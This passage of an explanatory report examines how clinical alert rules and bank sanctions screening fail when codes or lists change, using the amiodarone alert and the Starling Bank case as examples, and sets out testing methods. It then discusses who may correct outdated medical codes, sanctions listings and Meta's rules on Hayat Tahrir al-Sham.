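| A code does not belong | False alerts (cyclosporine eye drops) | Missing alerts (varenicline spray) |

Limiting every rule by route, the way a patient takes a drug, would create new errors. One organisation had an alert for patients who received two anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots. The software ignored duplicates with different routes, so no alert appeared when a doctor prescribed an anticoagulant injection to a patient already taking anticoagulant tablets. Ignoring such duplicates makes sense for an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal tablet but is dangerous for anticoagulants. Wright and colleagues therefore recommend deciding drug by drug whether to limit a rule by route.

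### Monitoring the number of alerts

The largest test of control charts covered here comes from a 576-bed hospital in Oregon. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined 226 alert rules over about five years. An expert looked at a graph of each rule's alerts and picked out 21 graphs that seemed abnormal. The researchers traced four to malfunctions and eight to expected changes, but could not explain the other nine. Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions before.

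One of them resembles the amiodarone case. The hospital had put a dummy drug record in the search list to make doctors use a particular set of orders for the anticoagulant enoxaparin, and the alert looked for that record. During routine maintenance, a new list replaced the dummy with the real drug record. Alerts fell from 60–100 a month to fewer than ten, which still appeared because some doctors had saved the dummy record in their own preferences. The paper dates the fall to May 2015 but the maintenance to July, so its account of the cause may be incomplete.

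The researchers could apply control charts to 154 of the rules. The charts flagged 62, including 18 of the 19 whose graphs the expert had judged abnormal. Measured against the expert's judgement rather than confirmed malfunctions, the charts had a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a positive predictive value of 29 per cent. Only three of the 62 flagged rules had confirmed malfunctions, but the researchers didn't investigate the 44 that had looked normal to the expert. The fourth confirmed malfunction was in a seasonal influenza alert, whose counts were unsuitable for the charts.

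Change-point methods look for a date on which the average count shifted. Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht, in *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring*, first remove the weekly pattern from the data. For each possible date c in a 14-day window, they then compare the likelihood of the counts with separate averages before and after that date, L_c, with the likelihood under a single average, L₀. The score is the largest difference:

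r* = max over c of (log L_c − log L₀)

*Change-Point Detection for Monitoring Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by Liu, Wright and colleagues, describes a later method that uses separate models for normal variation, one-day spikes and lasting shifts. On 14 rules with 22 known changes, the method took an average of 3.3 days to detect a change at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, a hospital that checks 201 rules every day would get about two false alarms a day.

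Both methods performed much worse on small changes. In simulations where the counts rose by a fifth or fell by a sixth, every method tested performed about as well as random guessing. In the invented example, the number of alerts falls by only about 2 per cent in two weeks, so a 14-day window is unlikely to detect the decline.

In *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) tested six models on four alerts with known faults, including the amiodarone alert. Five models found the faults in the lead alert and in a pneumococcal vaccine alert. For the amiodarone alert, the researchers report a detection only by the sixth model, E-Divisive with Median. Four alerts are too few to rank the models, but the result suggests that a hospital shouldn't rely on a single method to detect both sudden and gradual failures.

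A chart of alert counts will not reveal a rule that has been wrong in the same way since it was created. The varenicline error began on a particular date, but it probably affected too few patients to change the count visibly. Correcting a value set may also have little effect on the total. When staff excluded eye drops from the cyclosporine rule, the alert rate did not drop significantly.

### Override comments

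When doctors dismiss an alert, they can often type a reason. Aaron and colleagues analysed such comments written between May 2015 and March 2017 at Partners HealthCare, the hospital group that included Brigham and Women's. Over that period, 282 rules produced alerts, and 120 of them received at least ten comments. A researcher read up to 50 comments per rule and checked them against patients' charts and the rule's logic. The team classed 62 rules as broken and another 13 as needing improvement, together more than a quarter of the 282. A rule counted as broken if it produced even one alert contrary to its stated logic, so the total doesn't show how often the broken rules failed.

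The researchers also tried to rank the rules automatically. Ranking them by how often doctors commented was no better than a random order. Ranking them by words and punctuation that express annoyance put 16 faulty rules in the top 20, and a trained text classifier put 17 there. A random order would have averaged 12 or 13, because so many of the rules had faults. Partners chose a simpler solution and now emails all of the previous day's comments to the team that maintains the rules, with the annoyed ones highlighted.

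Comments can reveal faults present from the start, and some, such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!", explain the cause. But doctors can comment only on alerts they see. The amiodarone and varenicline faults kept alerts from appearing, so doctors could not have commented on the missing alerts.

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent framework with the same limitation. The researchers applied it to about 1,500 alerts that interrupt the user's work at Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system. They defined which alerts to examine, ranked them by number of overrides and plotted the trends. After a panel of more than thirty specialists discussed the results, the team decided what to correct first. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides between January and June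 2023.

One of the eleven alerts warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, around the time Mayo ended universal masking for COVID-19. Technical staff found no error in the rule's logic or recent change to it. Participants in the discussions linked the rise to several factors, including the new masking policy. The framework can therefore detect a rule that no longer fits hospital practice, but it starts from overridden alerts and excludes any alert that has stopped appearing.

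### Notices of new drugs and changed codes

A hospital can also check its rules when a code changes instead of waiting for the effects. Drug databases often gain new products daily or weekly. Wright and colleagues recommend an automated notice for each new drug, with a flag if it introduces a new route for an existing ingredient. This would have flagged the varenicline spray before any patient used it. They also suggest searching existing value sets for drugs that appear in both systemic forms, which act throughout the body, and local forms such as eye drops. In their experience, these value sets are often wrong.

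*Clinical Decision Support Malfunctions* (Kassakian, 2016), the thesis behind the Oregon study, shows that change notices alone are not enough to keep alerts working. The hospital's analysts received more than 200 notices a month and had to work out which ones affected their rules. In March 2014, a notice announced the closure of a department in the record system. Nobody updated an alert about missing height measurements that applied only to that department, so it stopped appearing, although the clinic still needed patients' heights to calculate chemotherapy doses.

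A more useful notice would list the rules that depend on the changed code. Wright and colleagues recommend tools that trace these dependencies. Such a tool would have shown that the thyroid rule depended on code 40. They also recommend testing existing rules after changes to the alert system and major software upgrades. The test patients need records with current codes. A test patient created before November 2009 would still have had code 40, so the amiodarone alert would have passed the test. These recommendations are plausible, but they come from case studies that didn't measure how many faults they prevent.

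### Models that take the same codes as input

The alerts in these studies came from written rules, so the studies don't measure how a trained model responds to a changed code. But a model that takes the same codes as input can fail in the same way.

One-hot encoding is a common way to give codes to a model. Each code from the training data gets its own position in a list of numbers, with a 1 if the patient has the code and a 0 otherwise. A model trained before November 2009 has no position for amiodarone code 7099. Some software stops with an error when it encounters an unknown code. Other software ignores the code and so encodes a patient on amiodarone as not taking the drug.

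Suppose a simple model estimates the risk of thyroid disease as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 1.5x))

where x is 1 for patients with code 40 and 0 for everyone else. A patient on amiodarone has a risk of 18 per cent under the old code and 5 per cent under the new one. If the hospital orders a test for anyone above 10 per cent, patients with the new code no longer qualify. A model with more inputs might lose less accuracy because it could infer part of the risk from, say, a diagnosis of irregular heartbeat. The error would then be smaller but harder to find. The model also continues to produce a prediction for every patient, so the number of predictions doesn't fall.

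The most direct check is again to count unmatched codes, this time those missing from the model's training vocabulary. Comparing the codes with the hospital's current drug list would not help, because 7099 is a valid entry there. Once outcomes are available, the hospital can also chart the residuals, the differences between outcomes and predictions, as Feng and colleagues suggest. This works best for a narrow group, such as patients with the new code. If they are 1 per cent of all patients, their average residual of 0.13 shifts the overall average by only 0.0013.

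A learned anomaly detector could flag records whose other codes suggest that a drug is missing. Röchner and Rothlauf (2023), in *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records*, tested two detectors on 21,104 German cancer records. Experts judged 28 per cent of the records flagged by each detector to be implausible, compared with 8 per cent of a random sample. But the detectors found only about a quarter of the implausible records in the random sample. They also rely on anomalies being rare, whereas after a code change every new patient on the drug has the same gap. A detector retrained on those records could learn to treat the gap as normal.

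Grouping products by ingredient before encoding them would avoid the amiodarone problem, provided somebody assigns the new code to the right ingredient. But it would also encode varenicline spray and tablets identically. A model that had learned to associate varenicline with smoking could then overestimate the risk of lung disease in a non-smoker who uses the spray for dry eyes, even though every code in the record was valid and recognized.

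## Testing whether a sanctions screening system uses the full current list

Sanctions screening is easier to test than a clinical alert because the government publishes a list of names, all of which should raise an alert. A bank can enter a listed name as a test customer and check whether the system flags it.

### From the official list to a decision

To screen its customers, a bank obtains the sanctions list from the government or a commercial supplier and loads it into its screening software. The software compares each customer's name with the names on the list and gives each pair a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, say 85 out of 100, the software raises an alert. An analyst then compares the customer's date of birth and other details with the list entry and clears the alert or passes it to a specialist.

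The comparison has to be approximate because people spell the same name in different ways. Traditional software uses fuzzy matching, which scores the similarity of two spellings by fixed rules. One common measure, edit distance, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into the other. "Aleksei" becomes "Alexey" in three edits.

Learned components can do some of the matching and some of the analyst's work. An embedding model turns each name into a list of numbers, so that similar names get similar numbers even in different alphabets. A language model can compare the customer's record with the list entry and assess whether they describe the same person. Some suppliers also use such models on the list before the bank receives it. OpenSanctions, which combines the lists of many governments, describes an experiment of this kind in *How LLMs are changing screening*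 (2026). One language model decides whether two entries are duplicates, another looks for reasons the decision might be wrong, and a person reviews the pair if the models disagree.

None of these models can match a customer to an entry that the software doesn't use. Let c be the share of the list in use, m the share of those entries for which the matcher finds the right customer, and d the share of the resulting alerts that reviewers handle correctly. The system catches a share c × m × d of the listed people among its customers. With 1.3 per cent of the list in use, it would catch only 1.3 per cent of those people even if the matcher and reviewers were perfect.

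### The Starling Bank case

Starling Bank screened its customers against about 1.3% of the sanctions list for more than five years. The Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator of British banks, explains in its *Final Notice* (2024) why it fined Starling. Because of a misconfiguration dating from July 2017, the software compared individual customers only with the 39 of 3,088 designated persons who had UK citizenship or residency.

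In January 2023, Starling's compliance staff began reviewing its screening and found that the software had produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers since 1 July 2022. The bank corrected the configuration in February and rechecked its 3.5 million customers within two weeks, which produced about 48,000 alerts. At least one designated person had opened an account during the four years the regulator examined.

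The official list was current, but Starling's software used an incomplete copy of it. The FCA attributes the incomplete copy to the software's configuration and weak controls, not to a learned model. The bank also rescreened existing customers only every 14 days, so even with a complete list, someone sanctioned the day after a rescreen could have kept using an account for almost two weeks.

Starling's written policy was to screen against the UK, EU, UN and US lists, but the regulator had already told the bank in March 2021 that it was using only the records of people with known links to the UK. Starling had no record of ever testing the software and collected no figures on alert volumes. It has since introduced daily screening, version control for its lists, regular configuration tests and reports on the number of alerts. The £28.96 million fine also covered more than 54,000 accounts that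 Starling opened for high-risk customers despite a ban, so its size doesn't reflect the screening fault alone.

According to the notice, the misconfiguration affected how the system matched customers to list entries. If the database held the complete list and the software filtered it only during matching, comparing the stored file with the official one would have shown no difference. A test customer with a listed name would have exposed the fault whether or not the stored list was complete.

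### How many names to plant

Suppose a tester draws n names at random from the official list and enters them exactly as they appear there. If the matcher finds every exact name in use, the probability that at least one test name raises no alert is

P = 1 − cⁿ

At Starling, c was 39/3,088, or 1.3 per cent, so testing one name chosen at random from the full list would have had a 98.7 per cent chance of exposing the fault.

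Small gaps are much harder to find. If 95 per cent of the list is in use, one name has only a 5 per cent chance of exposing the gap. For a 95 per cent chance of finding the gap, the number of names must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, so the tester needs 59 names, or 90 for a 99 per cent chance.

| Share of the list in use | Chance of detection with one name | Chance with 59 names | Names needed for a 95% chance |
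|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 98.7% | almost 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | almost 100% | 5 |
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The formula slightly overstates the numbers for a short list, because a tester wouldn't draw the same name twice. To find a gap of one in a thousand, testing every name is simpler. In the experiments in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), fuzzy matching took about seven milliseconds for 400 comparisons. At that speed, comparing 3,088 test customers with 3,088 entries would take less than three minutes.

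If the bank uses a sample, it must draw the names from the official list, because names from its own copy would all raise alerts, however incomplete the copy was. It must also choose the names at random. At Starling, a tester who picked only listed people living in Britain could have received an alert for every one of them.

A random sample can still miss a fault that affects one small group of entries. If the 20 newest designations are missing from a list of 3,088, testing 59 random names has only a 32 per cent chance of revealing this, but testing any name from the latest update is certain to reveal it. The tester should therefore add some names from every group that the software might treat differently. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that some screening systems in the regulator's own tests excluded one-word names and names containing digits by default.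 Others had a character limit, and names that exceeded it failed without raising an alert.

### What the number of alerts can reveal

Starling's recheck produced about 14 alerts per 1,000 customers. If new customers resemble existing ones, a similar bank that gains 10,000 customers in a month should expect about 137 alerts. If its system screened against only 39 of the listed names, and alerts were spread evenly over the list, it would expect about two. A month without alerts at a growing bank, as Starling had seven times in a row, is a strong warning that the system may not be using the full list.

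Most of these alerts are false, but they still show that the software is comparing names. True matches are too rare to test this. Among firms that reported automated or repeated screening to the FCA, 95 per cent had found no true match among their clients since 2022.

Alert counts reveal only large gaps in the screening list. For an expected count of 137, a control chart has a lower limit of about 102, so roughly a quarter of the alerts would have to disappear before the count fell below it. The chart would not detect the loss of 5 per cent of the list.

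The alert count is more informative just after a list update. At Starling, 48,000 alerts for 3,088 names came to about 16 per name, so 20 new names should produce around 300 alerts when the bank rescreens all its customers. But common names account for a large part of the total, and a single update may contain no common names. Several updates in a row without any new alerts suggest the updates aren't reaching the software.

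### The UK's change to a single list

On 28 January 2026 the UK stopped updating the Consolidated List, which Starling had used. The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the Treasury, had published it alongside the Foreign Office's broader UK Sanctions List. Since then, new designations have appeared only on the UK Sanctions List (UK government, *Moving to a single list for UK sanctions designations, 28 January 2026*). The old list remains available for reference, and its search page still works, with a notice from OFSI that it covers only designations made up to 28 January.

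A bank that still downloads the old list misses everyone designated since the change and continues to flag people whom the UK has since removed. The bank may not notice, because the download succeeds, the names load and alerts keep appearing. Test customers with names from 2025 also raise alerts, much as patients with the old drug code still triggered the amiodarone alert.

To detect this, a tester needs one name that the UK added after 28 January 2026 and one that it removed after that date. The bank should also compare the latest designation date in its copy with the latest one on the UK Sanctions List, because a log entry for a successful download today doesn't prove that the copy is current.

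The identifiers have also changed. People placed under financial sanctions before the change still have both a Unique ID and an OFSI Group ID, but new entries have only a Unique ID. In software that uses the Group ID as its key, every new entry has an empty key. The software might reject these entries, or treat them all as one record and keep only the last. In December 2025 the UK government warned that systems relying only on the Group ID would need an update.

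A bank can check for such losses by comparing the Unique IDs in the official file with those in its own copy. Every ID should appear in both. Comparing the number of entries is less reliable, because the totals would still match if the copy had missed 20 additions and 20 removals.

The two lists also differ in scope. The Consolidated List contained only financial sanctions, while the UK Sanctions List also includes immigration, trade and transport sanctions. Software that ignores the "Sanction Type" field could treat someone who is only banned from entering the UK as subject to an asset freeze. A separate list of 11 entities under specific Russia-related financial restrictions did not become part of the UK Sanctions List, so a bank that loads only the main list will miss them. This separate list is short enough for the tester to check every entry.

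Banks that buy their list from a supplier should run these comparisons against the government's file. In its tests, the FCA found errors, omissions and late updates in suppliers' lists. About two-thirds of the firms it proactively examined said they applied list updates within a day of notification.

Other reference data can also conflict with the sanctions list. Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026), an article on a website about sanctions enforcement, describes a supplier's directory of banks for routing cross-border payments. In March 2022, Bank of America learned that the directory included Russian banks that OFAC, the US sanctions authority, had blocked. This was one of four problems behind 475 apparent violations. A bank should therefore also screen its routing directories whenever the sanctions list changes.

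### Spelling variants

A complete list is of little use if the software can't match customers to the names on it. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) describes a listed person who opened an account at Halifax, a division of Bank of Scotland, in February 2023. The name on the customer's British passport differed from the listed name by two characters in the forename and one in the surname, and it left out the middle name. The character changes were common variants in transliteration from Russian. The software raised no sanctions alert, and the bank processed 24 payments worth £77,383. OFSI imposed a £160,000 penalty in November 2025.

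The bank already had the passport spelling in a commercial list of politically exposed persons (people with prominent public roles and their associates). That list produced an alert the day after the account opened, but the bank had not added the spelling to its sanctions screening. OFSI doesn't require banks to buy commercial lists, but it expects those with greater exposure to sanctions to add relevant information to their screening data.

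In the FCA's tests, 90 per cent of alerts for exact names identified the right party, compared with 75 per cent of those for slightly altered names. These are shares of alerts, so they don't show how many test names raised no alert.

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) measured such misses directly. The experiment used 7,103 entries from the UK and EU lists and 12,200 invented customers, 1,200 of whom represented listed people. Some of their names were spelled as a Turkish bank might record them, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman". The table shows the share of listed people for whom the software raised an alert.

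| Form of the name | Fuzzy matching | Fuzzy matching plus embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 100% | 100% |
| Changed word order or missing part | 100% | 100% |
| Typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Turkish spelling of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69% | 74% |

Each row represents 200 people, so the margin of error for the 69 per cent is about six percentage points. With 20 test names it would be about 20 points, too wide to tell whether a software update had helped. The results show that a matcher could look almost perfect in a test with only typing errors while missing nearly a third of another group. Huyut generated the variants by rule and in equal numbers, so the results cannot be used to estimate what share of listed customers a real bank would miss.

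To separate matching faults from list faults, the tester can enter a name exactly as it appears on the list, then a variant of it. If only the exact name raises an alert, the system is using the entry and the matcher needs work. If neither raises an alert, the tester should look for a missing entry or a filter that excludes this kind of name.

### Rule-based and learned matching compared

Allen and Hatfield, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, tested how well language models match organisations' names and addresses. They took 689 names and addresses from the US sanctions lists and paired each with four others: an identical one, an unrelated one, a variant that should match and a similar one that should not. Averaged over a range of thresholds, the language models produced 92 per cent fewer false matches than the best fuzzy method and found 11 per cent more true ones. Abbreviations accounted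 for part of the advantage over ordinary fuzzy matching. The gain in true matches fell from 40 per cent on raw text to about 17 per cent once the researchers had converted forms such as "Ltd" to "Limited" for both methods.

The experiment left out personal names and covered only ten countries whose main languages use the Latin alphabet. Half of its pairs were true matches, a far higher share than a bank would see. Allen and Hatfield also compared names in pairs instead of searching a whole list. Their larger language models averaged 0.45 seconds per pair. At that speed, comparing 3.5 million customers with 3,088 names one pair at a time would take about 154 years, while fuzzy matching would take just over two days. Newer models may be faster, but a bank would still want a quick method to select candidates before a language model examines them. The researchers tested such a combination on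 their pairs and almost halved the running time without losing accuracy.

In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) used a larger dataset of 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources. Analysts judged about two-thirds of the pairs, and the rest followed automatically from their decisions. The researchers compared language models with a matcher that OpenSanctions had used in practice. They call the matcher rule-based, although it is a logistic regression that combines 18 hand-built measures, such as the similarity of names and dates.

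The main score, F1, combines precision, the share of reported matches that are correct, with recall, the share of true matches found. The older matcher scored 91.3 per cent and the best language model, GPT-4o, scored 99.0 per cent. But F1 gives equal weight to false matches and missed matches, which have very different consequences. The older matcher missed about 6 of every 1,000 true matches, GPT-4o missed 9, and Claude Opus 4.5 missed 80 with its standard prompt. The language models' advantage came from far fewer false matches. A bank that replaced its matcher because of the F1 score could therefore miss more listed people.

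The data also contain only pairs that an earlier search had selected as possible matches. Listed people whom that search missed do not count as errors, though they can outnumber the errors that do count. In Huyut's experiment, fuzzy matching alone raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed people. Three language models then reviewed the alerts for the other 1,117 people, and each wrongly cleared between 17 and 25 of them.

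The models also sent fewer innocent customers to a specialist, between 0.6 and 16.9 per 1,000, compared with 24.4 for a rule that cleared an alert only if the dates of birth conflicted. But the models missed about 2 per cent of listed customers, while the rule missed none, once Huyut excluded 21 listed customers who had been given wrong dates of birth by mistake. Before that correction, the models had seemed about as safe as the rule.

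The three models made different errors. One treated small differences in dates as conflicts, despite instructions not to. Another often mistook variants of the same name for different names. The third usually described the evidence correctly but cleared the alert anyway. Huyut suggests using a rule to compare dates and the model only to judge names, but did not test this combination. The experiment used fairly small models with reasoning mode switched off, so stronger models might do better.

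### Alerts about people who are not listed, or no longer listed

Many false alerts concern namesakes. Smith and colleagues give the example of two men called Khalid Mehmood who are both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different fathers and national identity numbers, but the older matcher gave the pair a score of 0.98 out of 1. A better name comparison can't solve this, because the names are identical. The software needs other details, such as dates of birth, but the FCA found that these were sometimes missing from firms' customer records or filled in with placeholders.

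False alerts take up analysts' time and can delay an innocent customer's payment. Over a quarter of the firms in the FCA's review took three to five days to resolve an alert about a name. To avoid repeating the work, a bank can suppress an alert that an analyst has already cleared, but this can hide a real match if the list entry changes. For example, if an analyst clears a customer because the date of birth differs, and the government later corrects the date on the list, the alert should return. Starling changed its alert system after the 2023 review so that list updates would not leave such matches hidden.

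When a government removes someone from its list, alerts based on that entry should stop. Other lists may still include the person, so the software has to record which list each alert comes from. Confusing two lists can also hide a real match. In the Bank of Scotland case, a reviewer found that the customer had been sanctioned but wrongly concluded that both the EU and the UK had removed the name, when only the EU had. The account received another £75,000 before the bank restricted it four days later.

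A test can check only whether the software agrees with the list. If a listed group has become a country's government, an alert about it may be controversial, but it is still correct until the authority changes the listing.

### A test procedure

The bank should run the tests on the configuration it uses for real customers, because a separate test system may not have the same fault. It should repeat them after every change to the software or the list's format, and run the freshness test after every list update. Test customers need a hidden marker so that staff can remove them from reports to the authorities.

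| Aspect | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Compare the Unique IDs in the bank's copy with the government's file. Then enter every listed name, or a random sample plus names from special groups. | No ID is missing or left over, and every exact name raises an alert. |
| Freshness | Enter a name from the latest official update and measure the time from publication to the alert. | The alert appears within the bank's limit, for example one day. |
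| Spelling variants | Alter names that have already raised an alert in their exact form, using the languages of the bank's customers. | The share found is no lower than in the previous test, for each type of variant. |
| Removed names | Enter names that the government has removed, including some that remain on other lists. | The removed entry raises no alert, but entries on other lists still do. |
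| Alert volume | Chart the alerts per 1,000 new customers and the new alerts after each update. | The figures stay within their usual range and don't drop to zero. |

The freshness test for existing customers needs an invented name. The tester creates a customer with this name, then adds a matching test entry to the bank's copy of the list. The time until the alert shows how quickly the bank rescreens its customers. At Starling, it could have been up to 14 days. Deleting the entry afterwards tests whether the system picks up removals. A test with a real new designation is still needed, because the invented entry never passes through the download.

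All these tests use names that are on a list, but sanctions can also apply to companies that a listed person owns or controls. Mr. Sanctions' *OFSI penalizes Citibank £4.7 million for Russia sanctions breaches* (2026) describes a penalty that partly concerned such companies. A bank could test for them by entering an invented company with a listed person recorded as its owner. An alert would show that the software checks owners as well as customers, though this check works only where the bank's ownership records are correct.

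## Deciding who may correct an outdated category or listing

Before correcting a mismatch, people need to know where it is and who may change that part of the system. For example, a bank that finds a name missing from its copy of a sanctions list can add the name the same day. If the bank thinks the government should have taken someone off the list, it can write to the government, but it must keep blocking that person's payments.

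### Locating the fault

The first step is to check the facts, because an apparent mismatch may rest on a false report. For example, a newspaper might report that an armed group has dissolved when it has only changed its name. If the report is accurate, the next step is to check the official ontology. If the ontology is wrong or incomplete, only its owner can change it. Otherwise, the fault lies in the operator's copy or rules, in the learned component, or with the staff who review the learned component's output.

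| Location of the fault | Example | Who can correct it | What the operator can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the world | Reports disagree on whether a group has dissolved | Whoever can gather better evidence | Leave the entry alone and record the doubt |
| Official ontology | In September 2025, US coders had no code for medetomidine withdrawal | The standards body or government | Request a change and, where the law permits, add a local label or exception |
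| Installed copy or local rule | Starling Bank screened customers against 1.3 per cent of the list | The operator | Correct it at once and recheck past cases |
| Learned component or reviewers | A language model suggests a retired code | The operator or the model's supplier | Block or override the output |

How far an operator may depart from an official ontology depends on what the ontology is for. A hospital can attach its own label to patients with medetomidine withdrawal and still put the official code on the insurance claim. The label also makes the cases easy to find once a code exists. A bank has no such freedom with a sanctions list, because the list creates the legal duty. A social media platform has more freedom because it writes its own rules on speech, but it may have tied them to a government's list.

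The owner of the faulty part and anyone else who uses the same copy, such as a supplier's other customers, need to know about the problem. So do the people it affected, who are easier to forget. When the Boston hospital corrected its amiodarone rule, alerts reappeared for doctors who opened a patient's record, but a patient who had missed a thyroid test and moved away would not have been told.

### Who changes medical codes

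Anyone can propose a change to US diagnosis codes to the ICD-10 Coordination and Maintenance Committee, which discusses proposals in public each spring and autumn. The committee only advises, and the heads of the CDC's statistics centre and of CMS make the final decisions. New codes take effect in April or October, at least ten months after the proposal deadline. If a proposal fails, the usual remedy is to revise and resubmit it.

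The World Health Organization (WHO) maintains ICD-11, the international edition, which took effect in 2022. Anyone can register on its website and propose a change, which expert committees then assess. The WHO publishes a new release every year, but it changes the categories used for international statistics only every five years, so that countries can compare their figures over time. Each country decides when to adopt the new edition. American hospitals still use ICD-10-CM, so a new ICD-11 code doesn't help them until the US committee creates an equivalent code.

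The United States left the WHO in January 2026, but updates to the US codes continued because the country maintains its own edition. The October 2026 changes arrived on the usual date. Over time, the US and international codes may become harder to keep consistent.

### Who changes sanctions lists

Sanctions lists change without a fixed timetable. A committee of all fifteen members of the Security Council decides by consensus on changes to the UN list for Islamic State and al-Qaida. When an entry changes, UN staff email the update to governments, which apply it under their own laws. The committee removed Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Syrian group whose leader is now the country's president, on Friday 27 February 2026. According to the FCDO's *Sanctions Notice* (2026), the UK updated its list the following Monday.

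The committee last amended the HTS entry in November 2021. The text reproduced in the removal notice (UN Security Council, 2026) still described the group as aligned with al-Qaida and engaged in terrorist operations, although the Syrian government had by then told the committee that HTS no longer existed. Jusoor's *UN Removes HTS from its Sanctions List* (2026) notes that the committee's summary of reasons for the listing cited no activity by the group since 2017.

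An owner can also correct the details of an entry without lifting the sanctions. According to the United Nations, the committee amended the entry for HTS's leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, on 16 October 2025, more than eight months after he became president. He remained under sanctions until the Security Council removed him from the list three weeks later.

The US State Department can designate the same group as a Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) under one law and a Specially Designated Global Terrorist (SDGT) under another, and it can revoke either designation without the other. A decision can also be published some time after it is made. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises US regulations, the State Department revoked al-Sharaa's own SDGT designation on 7 November 2025, but the notice did not appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, until 1 December.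 A system that relied on the journal alone would have treated him as listed for 24 days after the revocation.

People and groups on the Islamic State and al-Qaida list can petition an independent Ombudsperson, who investigates and reports to the committee. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the entry lapses after 60 days unless the committee agrees unanimously to keep it or a member refers the case to the full Security Council. The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025) reports a removal that followed such a petition. Other UN lists have a weaker procedure, in which an office passes requests to the relevant committee. In the US, the UK and the EU, a listed party can ask the authority to reconsider and can also go to court.

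These procedures are for the listed party. If a bank blocks someone's payment because he shares a listed person's name, he has to complain to the bank, since the official entry is correct.

### HTS on Meta's platforms

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) grew out of al-Qaida's affiliate in Syria and led the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad between 27 November and 8 December 2024. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, listed it as a dangerous organisation. The strictest tier of Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy includes every group and person that the US has designated as a Foreign Terrorist Organization or Specially Designated Global Terrorist. Users may report on such groups, discuss them neutrally or condemn them, but Meta removes the post if that purpose is unclear. It treats a quotation without comment as "channeling" the group's communications, which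 counts as support.

The Oversight Board's *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025) concerns two posts that Meta removed under this policy. Meta created the Board to review its moderation, and the Board's rulings on individual posts are binding. On 28 November 2024, a Facebook user who later identified as a journalist posted a video of an HTS commander urging fighters to attack Assad's forces. Meta removed it within 15 minutes, after almost 5,000 views. On 7 December, the day before HTS took Damascus, a public page posted a photograph of al-Sharaa with part of a speech in which he told fighters to save their bullets for the enemy. Automated detection caught the post within minutes.

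| Date | Event | Days since al-Sharaa became president |
|---|---|---|
| 28 November and 7 December 2024 | Meta removes the two posts | |
| 29 January 2025 | Al-Sharaa becomes interim president | 0 |
| 25 February 2025 | Meta starts allowing his official statements as president | 27 |
| 20 May 2025 | Meta also allows other references to him, including positive ones | 111 |
| 8 July 2025 | The US revokes HTS's FTO designation | 160 |
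| 2 October 2025 | The Oversight Board overturns both removals | 246 |
| 7 November 2025 | The US revokes al-Sharaa's SDGT designation | 282 |
| 27 February 2026 | The UN removes HTS from its list | 394 |
| 24 August 2026 | The US revokes HTS's SDGT designation | 572 |

In late 2024 HTS was an armed group at war, and both the UN and the US still listed it, so an outdated listing did not cause the two removals. The whole Board agreed that the posts broke Meta's rules on dangerous organisations and on incitement to violence, but its members disagreed about whether Meta should have made an exception.

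The mismatch began in January 2025, when a man on Meta's list became Syria's head of state. Under the ordinary rule, Syrians who reposted a statement by their president without comment now counted as supporting a terrorist. Many former HTS members also took senior posts in the new government.

Meta made a different kind of error when it removed a Facebook reply that linked to Wikipedia's article on HTS. The user had written that HTS was one of the groups that drove out the Assad regime. In *Link to Wikipedia Article on Hayat Tahrir al-Sham* (2025), Meta acknowledges that the removal was a mistake. Its existing rules already allowed the reply, so changing the list would not have been the right fix.

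### The Oversight Board's disagreement

Meta removed the two posts for several reasons. HTS appeared to have produced the video itself, and the user had shared it in full with a caption that only repeated facts from the speech. The photograph had no caption. Meta also argued in an earlier case that if users could freely share official communications, listed groups could get around the ban through other people's accounts. It did not consider the posts newsworthy enough for an exception, given the threats they contained, the speakers' positions and the atrocities all sides had committed.

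The majority of the Board thought Syrians' need for information outweighed these risks. Assad's government controlled the traditional media and arrested people for critical posts, so many Syrians relied on social media to learn where the fighting was. They could learn from the video that a new phase of the war had been announced, and from the photograph that the rebels had taken cities and were heading for Damascus. Both speeches addressed fighters who already had their orders, so the majority saw little chance that a repost would cause more violence. It also thought people under surveillance might have good reasons not to add comments.

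Meta's rules had also favoured one side, because they allowed some calls for violence against listed groups but none against regular armies. Assad's supporters could therefore post threats against HTS, while HTS's supporters could not post threats against Assad's army, regardless of what either side had done.

The minority would have upheld both removals because senior leaders of a group recently involved in serious violations of international law were giving orders to kill, and the users had added no criticism or context. The minority found almost nothing in the posts that would help a civilian stay safe, and thought that Syrians could find more objective updates elsewhere on social media. It also pointed to earlier cases from Sudan and Ethiopia in which the Board had supported removing similar calls to violence.

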